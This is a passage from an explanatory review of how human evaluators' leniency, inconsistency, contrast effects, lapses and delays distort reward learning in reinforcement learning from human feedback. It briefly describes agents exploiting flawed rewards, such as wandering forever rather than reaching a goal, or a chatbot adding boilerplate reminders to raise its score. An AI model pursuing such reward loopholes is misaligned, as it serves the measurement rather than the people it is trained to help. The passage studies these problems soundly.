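Leniency may also depend on the robot's appearance. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people judged a robot that displayed either a plain face or a cute one with larger eyes. They gave the cute version 2.65 times as much positive as negative feedback, and the plain one 1.71 times as much. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.061), so this is only weak evidence. If the effect is real, an evaluator who is lenient with one robot may not be as lenient with another.

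### How generous feedback can keep an agent from finishing

The harm from a generous evaluator depends on how the program uses the ratings. A constant $c$ added to the rating of every step cancels out when the program compares clips of equal length. But a reinforcement learning agent that adds up reward over an episode gets an extra $c$ for every step it takes. If $c$ is positive, the agent can earn more reward by making the episode last longer.

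Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied "reward positivity", the tendency of trainers to give more positive than negative reward. Of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier studies, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of those 45 had Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game.

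The effect on behaviour depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much the agent values future reward. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. If an evaluator gives an average of +0.2 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, wandering forever is worth

$$0.2\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.2}{1-0.99} = 20$$

Reaching a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode is worth much less than continuing, so an agent that maximises its reward will avoid the goal, even from the square next to it. With these rewards, it heads for the goal only if $0.2/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.8.

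A second evaluator might have the same preferences but rate everything 0.3 lower. Wandering then earns -0.1 per step, or -10 in total, and reaching the goal earns 0.7, so an agent trained on these ratings goes to the goal. The two evaluators' ratings train opposite behavior, even though the evaluators would agree on every comparison between clips of equal length.

The figure of 0.2 is realistic. In the dog-training experiment, Ho and colleagues found that feedback for walking a six-step loop added up to 1.2 on average, or 0.2 per step, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. They think people meant their feedback as comments on whether each step was right, and didn't expect the dog to add it up. A later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, develops this distinction. An evaluator's tendency to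 give positive rewards can therefore come from how they understand the purpose of feedback, as well as from generosity.

Knox and Stone call these rewarding loops "positive circuits". They first tested for the problem using reward models trained on feedback from 19 people who had taught an agent to drive a car up a hill. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. But the trainers had worked with agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that also took future reward into account.

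A second experiment addressed that objection by having people train agents in a maze in real time, at one of five discount factors. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Within each group, the trainers whose agents never reached the goal had the highest ratios of positive to negative reward. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but the pattern is direct evidence that differences in generosity between evaluators can determine whether an agent succeeds. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers seem to have adapted, since most trainers at the two highest discount factors gave more negative reward than positive.

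TAMER avoids positive circuits by setting $\gamma$ to 0, so that the agent considers only the predicted feedback for its next action. Another solution is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, so that finishing doesn't stop it from earning reward. A constant added to every reward then no longer changes which policy is best. When Knox and Stone changed the maze task in this way, agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ had the highest rate of full success. The problem partly returned with an algorithm that mainly updated its estimates for nearby states, as many algorithms for larger tasks do.

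Comparisons don't completely solve the problem either, because they remove the evaluator's own offset without showing what the offset should be. Knox and colleagues proved that when episodes can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to identify a suitable reward function under the usual model of preferences.

GUIDE's Find Treasure task is partly protected against lenient evaluators because it deducts 1 point per step, so even the most generous evaluator can't give wandering a positive total.

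### Three psychiatrists with the same instructions

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert evaluators agree when given careful instructions. They wrote prompts about mental health problems and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rubric together, practising on examples and discussing their differences.

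Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to differences between responses that the raters agree on. The denominator adds the variance due to some raters scoring higher than others and all remaining variance, including that caused by one rater's dislike of a particular kind of response. A value of 1 means all raters give identical scores, while a value near 0 means a score depends almost entirely on who gave it and on noise. Jafari and colleagues use a convention that classes values below 0.40 as poor.

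All eight factors fell below 0.40, ranging from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a response explains the AI's limits and recommends professional help. Only about 9% of the variance in scores on this last factor reflected differences between the responses.

The average scores for four of the factors show that the psychiatrists differed in more than overall strictness:

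| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Rater C was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but gave the highest scores for severity of harm, where the rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. The article's discussion contradicts the rubric by treating high scores as more harm. If the raters followed the rubric, Rater C was the most lenient on harm, so no single number can describe this rater's strictness. The raters also seem to have understood the factors differently. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901, as if they were nearly the same quality, while Rater C's correlated at 0.051.

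Interviews showed why the raters scored boundaries so differently. Rater C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. Both psychiatrists applied a clear standard, and Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have made them agree unless one of them gave up a reasonable clinical view.

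Jafari and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but the scores indicate what one would learn. If Rater C were the only evaluator, a model that always predicted a 2 would be right 92% of the time, including on held-out scores from Rater C. Almost everything else a model could learn from those scores would concern the explicit reminder, so a chatbot could most reliably increase its reward by adding one. A model fitted to Rater A's scores would instead reward a referral to professional help. Turning Rater C's scores into comparisons would remove the overall severity, but about 85% of the pairs would be ties at 2, which give the model little to learn from.

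Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the whole profession. Each also scored every response only once, so the study can't separate lasting disagreements from momentary inconsistency on individual responses. But the pattern on boundaries is too regular to be mostly noise. Disagreement across all the factors was also greater for responses about suicidal thoughts than for those about ADHD, so the choice of a single expert could matter most where a bad response would do the most harm.

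## Why one evaluator judges the same behaviour differently at different times

The three psychiatrists scored each chatbot response only once, so we can't tell from their scores how consistently each of them would judge the same response. To measure that, researchers have to show the same person the same behaviour again. Random differences between the two judgments are evaluator noise. But people's standards can also shift in one direction during a session, or depend on what the agent just did.

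### Asking the same person twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of them rated each movement good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the same clips played again in the same order. Yu and colleagues didn't mention the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed it.

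| Scale | What counts as agreeing with oneself | Average agreement | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column is calculated for an evaluator who picks every answer on the scale equally often. Real evaluators favour some answers, which raises the agreement they would reach by chance.

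Yu and colleagues conclude that the 0-to-10 scale is as consistent as the two buttons if one ignores small mismatches. This allowance is fairly generous, since it counts a 4 and a 6 as the same rating.

The result for the two buttons implies a sizeable error rate. Suppose a person has a settled view of every clip but presses the wrong button with probability $e$, independently each time. Their two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

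$$P(\text{match}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A match rate of 0.763 gives an $e$ of about 0.14. On these assumptions, about one press in seven was wrong, even though Yu and colleagues had chosen the task because it was easy to understand.

Of the 90 participants, 48 were more generous on average the second time and 26 were harsher, counting only shifts of more than 0.5 on the 0-to-10 scale or more than 5 percentage points on the buttons. A 5-point shift on the buttons could be chance, because someone who changes 24 answers out of 100 at random will typically end up with about 5 more or 5 fewer approvals. A significance test for each person is more informative, and it showed a change in how they rated for 15 of the 45 people with buttons and 27 of the 45 with the scale.

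The robot's movements were identical in both halves of the study, which took about half an hour, so these people's standards had changed. A reward model fitted to all 200 ratings would learn the average of the two standards.

People also change their choices between two options. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own chat history. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. When they had first called an answer much better, they chose it again 34 times out of 46 (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they chose it again 17 times out of 29 (58.6%). The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will repeat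 stronger preferences more often, but with so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance.

By the formula above, a match rate of 68% means 20% of the choices were wrong. The random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for would make only 5% of choices wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a person's wishes can really change in three days, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for further mistakes on close pairs. But even for answers that people had called much better, the formula gives an error rate of about 15%.

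Repeated questions are easy to build into data collection. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people which of five actions they would want from a robot in each of 1,800 scenes, and showed 20 of the scenes twice. The benchmark gives more weight to people whose answers to the repeated scenes were more consistent. A project with one evaluator can't shift weight to other people, but repeats would still show how noisy that person's feedback is.

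High self-agreement doesn't guarantee useful feedback, however. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot's attempts at the card game Set from 1 to 10. A simple formula fitted to each person's scores explained 84% of the variation on average, so most people scored consistently. But they gave partial credit for different things, and networks trained on the 36 formulas solved from 3.2% to 100% of new boards.

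### When there is no settled opinion to repeat

Averaging repeated judgments makes sense if a person has a settled opinion and reports it imperfectly. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who label data for language models often have no settled opinion. The idea comes from survey research, where people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers.

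Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person said hello to a chatbot on three occasions, received the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

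Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the exchange was identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion but had to enter a number, as with the greeting. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from what they happen to notice. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like slips, and the last looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking.

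Like the person rating the greeting, an evaluator in Find Treasure may often have nothing to judge, for example when the agent turns round in an empty corridor, but the program still records a rating.

A second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much wording matters. 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Nobody rated an identical request twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for such a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

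Two of the pairs show different kinds of inconsistency. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, the average ratings were 48 and 49, but 22% of people rated the two requests more than 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out across people, so they look like noise. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, so one wording generally seemed more dangerous. One person rated the two requests 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some readers might see a real difference between the reactor requests.

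Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how inconsistency affects the final labels. For each person and topic, they divided the variance of the person's ratings on that topic by the variance of a random selection of that person's ratings. The half of the raters with higher ratios judged the requests 13 points less harmful on average, which is the lean towards permissive judgments mentioned earlier. The ratio is an imperfect measure of inconsistency because requests on one topic can differ in how harmful they are, and a careful rater should give them different scores.

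To imitate a small labelling project, Ghafouri and colleagues drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine the two.

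Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, where a small change in the panel can flip the verdict. Even using only a random half of the raters would flip some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and psychological measures explained very little of the inconsistency, so a project that needs one consistent evaluator can't expect to find one with a questionnaire.

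### Praise for getting better

An evaluator's feedback can be policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action itself. For example, an evaluator might praise wall-following in the second minute because it improves on pushing against the wall, then mark it down in the eighth because the agent has since learned a faster way to search. Such a change doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator has changed their mind or lost concentration.

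*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a virtual dog to test whether people's ratings of a behaviour depend on how well the learner was already performing. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants read that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants rated every step on a slider from -50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

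Each participant trained a dog for three episodes. The dog's behaviour differed between groups in the first two episodes, but every dog took the detour in the third. The table shows how participants rated the first step of the third episode, which was the same for everyone.

| First two episodes | Third episode | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
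| Good | Alright | -10.8 | -18 |

People tended to praise the step when the dog had previously behaved badly, and to criticise it when the dog's earlier behaviour had been alright or good. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody rated the same step against two different histories. The study therefore did not directly show that a single evaluator's ratings change this way as an agent improves, though that is a natural inference. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Policy dependence would explain that, but so would tiredness.

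### COACH and the advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as usual. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from state $s$ onward. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse.

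Suppose that, at one spot in the maze, pushing against the wall is worth 0, following the wall 5 and heading for the treasure 10. These numbers are invented, but the argument follows one that MacGlashan and colleagues make with three unnamed actions. If the agent already behaves well everywhere else, the three values stay fixed while its habit at this spot changes. The advantages are then as follows.

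| What the agent usually does here | Push against the wall | Follow the wall | Head for the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes against the wall | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Follows the wall | -5 | 0 | +5 |
| Heads for the treasure | -10 | -5 | 0 |

The evaluator at first praises the agent for following the wall, and later criticises it for the same behaviour. The evaluator also praises the agent less and less for heading towards the treasure, and stops once it does so reliably. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in both ways.

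The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. If a dog has always taken the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0, but people rated it -18.3. The formula also predicts harsher ratings for a dog that has got worse than for one that has stayed the same, and the experiment didn't find that. Perhaps people were annoyed that a dog which had taken the same detour twice was still taking it after being corrected.

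The formula also doesn't explain why people praise more than they criticise. $V$ is the average of $Q$ over what the agent usually does, so the advantages average out to zero. A trainer who gave exact advantages would therefore give equal amounts of praise and criticism, but nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers gave more praise. Yu and colleagues correlated people's ratings with advantages to compare the two rating scales, but they didn't test whether advantages fit people's feedback better than other quantities do.

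#### How COACH uses the feedback

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, has no reward model. It uses each piece of feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\pi(s,a)\,\frac{f}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The numbers $\theta$ determine the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each change. Moving $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\pi(s,a)$ makes action $a$ more likely. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and silence does not change it. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of the action, corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often.

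MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. The result still holds if the trainer adds the same constant to the feedback for every action in a state, so in theory a trainer who is generous about everything does no harm. But the trainer has to judge how the agent usually behaves, and can only do so by watching it.

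#### How a fixed reward model misreads the same feedback

A network like GUIDE's learns one value for each state and action, so it averages ratings that the evaluator gave against different baselines. Suppose that three quarters of the ratings for following the wall come from early in training, when the agent usually pushed against it, and the rest come from the end, when the agent usually headed for the treasure. With the advantages from the table, the average is

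$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times (-5) = 2.5$$

The agent rarely headed for the treasure early on, so perhaps only a tenth of the ratings for doing so come from that stage. Their average is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$$

The network therefore predicts a higher rating for following the wall than for heading towards the treasure, even though the evaluator rated heading towards the treasure 5 points higher at both stages. In the post-guidance phase, those predictions would reward the agent for returning to the wall. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not change either average. Turning the ratings into comparisons doesn't help if the program pairs an early rating with a late one, which is a reason to compare ratings only within short windows.

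MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards that added up to a large one. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

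This happened because TAMER treats each reward as an example of the correct value. For example, if its model predicts 6 for staying and 4 for driving forward, a reward of 1 for staying pulls that prediction towards 1, and it can fall below 4. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

COACH learned all five of the behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts, partly because it forgot earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of fading feedback that COACH can use, so the comparison doesn't show how the two algorithms would perform with an ordinary trainer. COACH also has no substitute for the trainer's feedback, so its policy stops changing when the trainer leaves. It therefore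 can't extend ten minutes of someone's time into an hour of training, as GUIDE does.

### Rating an agent against the one before

Ratings can also shift when nobody is trying to teach anything. People can judge something as worse because they have just seen something better, or the reverse. Psychologists call this a contrast effect and have found it among sports judges and people who mark essays.

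Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, looked for contrast effects in feedback to game-playing agents. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk for six trials of 150 each. Three trials used different Atari games (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), and the other three were variations on Pong. Each person watched two videos of an agent playing and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The first video showed a beginner, an expert or a middling agent, which scored roughly half as much as a very good one. The second always showed a middling agent. Only one of the Pong variations showed the game score in the videos.

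Ramesh and colleagues found that, in all three games, people who had just watched a beginner rated the middling agent higher than people who saw a middling agent first, and people who had just watched an expert rated it lower. Each group contained 31 to 41 people after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check.

The test statistics indicate the size of the effect. A randomly chosen person who had just watched a beginner gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about two times in three, counting ties as half. Watching an expert had about as large an effect in the opposite direction. So the preceding agent clearly influenced ratings, but many people rated against the trend.

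In the variations on Pong, showing the game score didn't remove the influence of having watched a beginner, but the influence of having watched an expert was weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). Both effects were still present when the agent in the second video had completed 60% of its training instead of 40%. At 80%, the evidence was unclear, perhaps because people could hardly tell that agent from the expert.

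Ramesh and colleagues suggest that contrast effects might explain the changes in feedback that other researchers had attributed to policy dependence. Both explanations predict shifts in the same direction, but a policy-dependent shift may be deliberate, as when people training a dog praise an improvement. The people rating Atari videos had a scale with fixed labels from terrible to excellent and no agent to encourage, so their shift looks more like an error of perception. The baseline may also differ, because evaluators giving policy-dependent feedback compare an action with what the agent usually does, whereas a contrast effect can come from a single unusually good game just before. Since an agent's performance often fluctuates during training, an evaluator could become harsher after one lucky episode even though the agent's general ability hadn't changed.

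#### Simulating a trainer who gets harder to please

To estimate the effect on learning, Ramesh and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with simulated trainers. Each simulated trainer started from the game's own reward $R_e$ and multiplied it by a damping factor:

$$R_h(s_t,a_t) = L(C_t)\,R_e(s_t,a_t)$$

$C_t$ is the agent's highest score so far. The factor $L$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as that score rises, either linearly or exponentially. Pong also has penalties, which the simulated trainer made heavier as the agent improved. Depending on the run, the trainer updated the factor once halfway through training, every 2 million steps, or at every new high score. The table gives the agents' average scores near the end of 10 million steps.

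| When the trainer updates the factor | Shape of damping | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, halfway | Linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, halfway | Exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps | Linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps | Exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
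| Every new high score | Linear | -20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every new high score | Exponential | -6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

In the worst cases, the Breakout score fell from 24.2 to 0.3 when the trainer applied exponential damping at every new high score, and the Pong agent lost almost every point in the linear version. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that agents learn worse when the trainer's standards change more often or more sharply.

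The table has many exceptions to that conclusion. Seven of the 24 damped results are better than the result without damping. A single linear change halfway through improved the score in every game and doubled it in Beam Rider. Linear damping at every high score also did slightly better than no damping in Beam Rider. When the factor changed at every high score, the gentler linear version did more harm than the exponential one in Pong and Space Invaders. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the table includes no measure of variation between runs.

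Ramesh and colleagues chose the damping rule to agree with the theory of contrast effects and with earlier reports of dwindling feedback, but they didn't fit it to the ratings from their own experiment. The people in that experiment became more generous after watching a weak agent. The simulated trainer never does, because the damping factor depends on the best score so far and can't recover after a bad game. Outside Pong, the rule also only shrinks rewards, so it doesn't reproduce the shift from praise to criticism seen in the people who trained the virtual dog.

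The harm in those games probably comes from how the algorithm learns. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but rewards that keep changing in size, or shrink almost to nothing, are hard to learn from. The agents received the damped rewards directly as they played, whereas a reward model fitted to the same feedback would mix the generous early ratings with the strict later ones. Nobody has measured how much damage that would do with contrast effects as large as those Ramesh and colleagues found in people.

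## Fatigue, lapses of attention and late responses

Tired or distracted evaluators give some feedback that has little to do with the behaviour on the screen. They may answer without looking, fail to answer, or answer so late that the program applies the feedback to the wrong moment. Lapses do less harm when they are random than when they depend on what the agent is doing.

### Answering without looking

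Suppose an attentive evaluator would prefer behaviour A to behaviour B in a share $p$ of comparisons. On a fraction $q$ of them, the evaluator's attention lapses and they pick one at random. Half of these guesses favour A, so the share of labels favouring A is

$$\tilde{p} = (1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{2}$$

If an evaluator prefers one response with probability 0.90 but answers 20% of comparisons at random, they choose that response with probability $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. This reduces the gap between the two rewards in the Bradley-Terry model from $\log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$ to $\log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52$.

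| True preference for A | Preference in the labels | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 |

A still gets the higher reward, because random answers only pull the probability towards 0.5. But strong preferences shrink much more than weak ones, which can change whether an agent chooses one very good action or several fairly good ones. Suppose the evaluator prefers one action to standing still 99% of the time, which makes it worth 4.60, and another 80% of the time, which makes it worth 1.39. The first is worth slightly more than three of the second. If 20% of answers are random, the fitted values are 2.11 and 1.05, so three of the second are worth more than the first.

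An evaluator who calls the clips equal whenever they weren't watching has the same effect, on average, as one who guesses at random, since the program records a tie as 0.5. Always choosing the same side is riskier. Survey researchers call this "straightlining", as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. If the program shuffles the two clips, straightlining also amounts to random guessing. But if A is always on the right and the evaluator chooses the left clip during lapses, which affect 20% of comparisons, a true preference of 0.60 for A is recorded as $0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.48$, and B gets the higher reward.

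Agents can tolerate a fair number of random errors. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) trained a small robot car to navigate a maze using a camera pointed at the evaluator's face. Happy expressions counted as +1, and expressions such as anger or sadness as -1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. If such errors are equally likely for every action, they shrink the average feedback to 70% of its true value ($0.85 - 0.15$) without changing how the actions rank. The maze test was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, and the algorithm also learns from the environment's own reward.

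### Lapses that depend on the behaviour

The order of behaviours can change when evaluators pay less attention to some than to others. Suppose A and B have each been compared with a third behaviour, C, but not with each other. An attentive evaluator would choose A over C 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The real evaluator guesses on 60% of the comparisons involving A and 10% of those involving B.

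| Comparison | True preference | Lapses | Preference in the labels | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 0.90 | 60% | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| B against C | 0.80 | 10% | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.21 |

The reward model now ranks B above A. More labels with the same pattern of lapses would only make it more certain of this.

Lapses could cluster on the agent's best behaviour because it appears last. An agent usually needs time to discover its best strategy, and by then the evaluator has been working the longest. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if fatigue lowers label quality and the questions don't come in random order, the later labels suffer most. Shuffling the questions only partly solves this, because nobody can judge behaviour that the agent hasn't produced yet.

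Long episodes can cause the same problem with ratings. In Find Treasure, an episode lasts longer when the agent searches badly, which gives the evaluator more time to get bored. Say that efficient searching deserves 0.5 and dawdling deserves 0.2, and that the cursor rests at 0.8 whenever the evaluator looks away. If they look away during 10% of the efficient searching and 60% of the dawdling, the average ratings are

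$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.53$$

$$0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

The feedback network would therefore rate dawdling slightly higher than efficient searching. If the evaluator looked away equally often during both, efficient searching would keep the higher average.

### Failing to answer

Missing feedback does less damage than wrong feedback if the gaps are random. The reward model has less data, so its estimates are noisier, but it still estimates the same quantity. But if an evaluator tends to go silent during one kind of behaviour, the model has to estimate that behaviour's value from feedback on other behaviours.

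Arakawa and colleagues also simulated missing feedback in an 8-by-8 maze. Their simulated evaluator gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and -1 otherwise. Less frequent feedback slowed learning, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly because it learns only from human feedback. In another test, the evaluator left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then appeared to stop improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the environment's reward because it combines a model of the evaluator's feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning.

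People may give less informative answers if a system asks for feedback more often to avoid silence. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 48 people sorted objects in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot carried their crates. Some participants could open a feedback window whenever they wanted and say whether the robot was keeping enough distance. For the others, the window appeared after every third crate the robot delivered. The analysis excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a system with any one of them as its only evaluator would have had nothing to learn from.

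People who received prompts gave more feedback (9.2 answers on average, compared with 5.2), and more of it was positive (93%, compared with 78%). But volunteered feedback was a better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that by the time a prompt appeared, people were responding to recent events rather than to the moment that had worried them. They also acknowledge that each prompt coincided with a completed delivery, which may have encouraged approval, and that the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was technically sufficient. The sessions lasted 15 minutes at most, so the study wasn't a test of fatigue.

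### Answering late

Evaluators need time to see what an agent has done, judge it and enter a rating. If an evaluator takes $d$ seconds and the program assumes a delay of $d_0$, a rating given at time $t$ refers to what happened at $t-d$, but the program attaches it to what happened at $t-d_0$. The program therefore places the rating $d-d_0$ seconds too late when the evaluator is slower than assumed, and too early when they are faster.

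GUIDE assumed the same fixed delay for everyone, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks, although Zhang and colleagues note that reaction times vary between people and tasks. Suppose an evaluator in Find Treasure takes two seconds to respond. The agent takes a wrong turn five seconds into the episode and turns back at six seconds. The evaluator's low rating for the wrong turn arrives at seven seconds, and the program subtracts one second and applies the rating to the turn back. The agent gets a low reward for correcting its mistake, while the wrong turn gets the rating the evaluator intended for what the agent was doing one second earlier.

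A one-second timing error hardly matters on a long straight corridor, where the agent does the same thing throughout. It matters most when the behaviour changes quickly, as at a turning. Repetition helps if different actions follow the wrong turn on different occasions, because it spreads the blame among them. But if the agent nearly always turns back after a wrong turn, turning back nearly always gets the blame.

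Arakawa and colleagues tested the effect of delay in their maze. The simulated feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. An agent that added the feedback to the environment's reward did better than one that ignored it, but this advantage disappeared when the feedback was delayed. DQN-TAMER handled the delay better by spreading each piece of feedback over several recent steps, even though it treated all three delays as equally likely. A program may therefore be able to handle late feedback without being given an evaluator's exact delay. But Poole and Lee caution that it is unclear how well the simulated feedback represents feedback from real people.

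GUIDE offers some indirect evidence. In its Hide-and-Seek task, where the agent chases a moving opponent, people who did better on a reaction-time test tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues think this is because faster ratings were better matched to the agent's actions. That is reasonable, but the finding is a correlation, and people with quick reactions may also have other useful abilities.

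Arakawa and colleagues suggest that response delay also depends on concentration. If someone slows from one second to two over a session, a one-second correction is accurate at first but places the last ratings a second too late. The feedback network would then learn from a mixture of correctly and incorrectly placed ratings.

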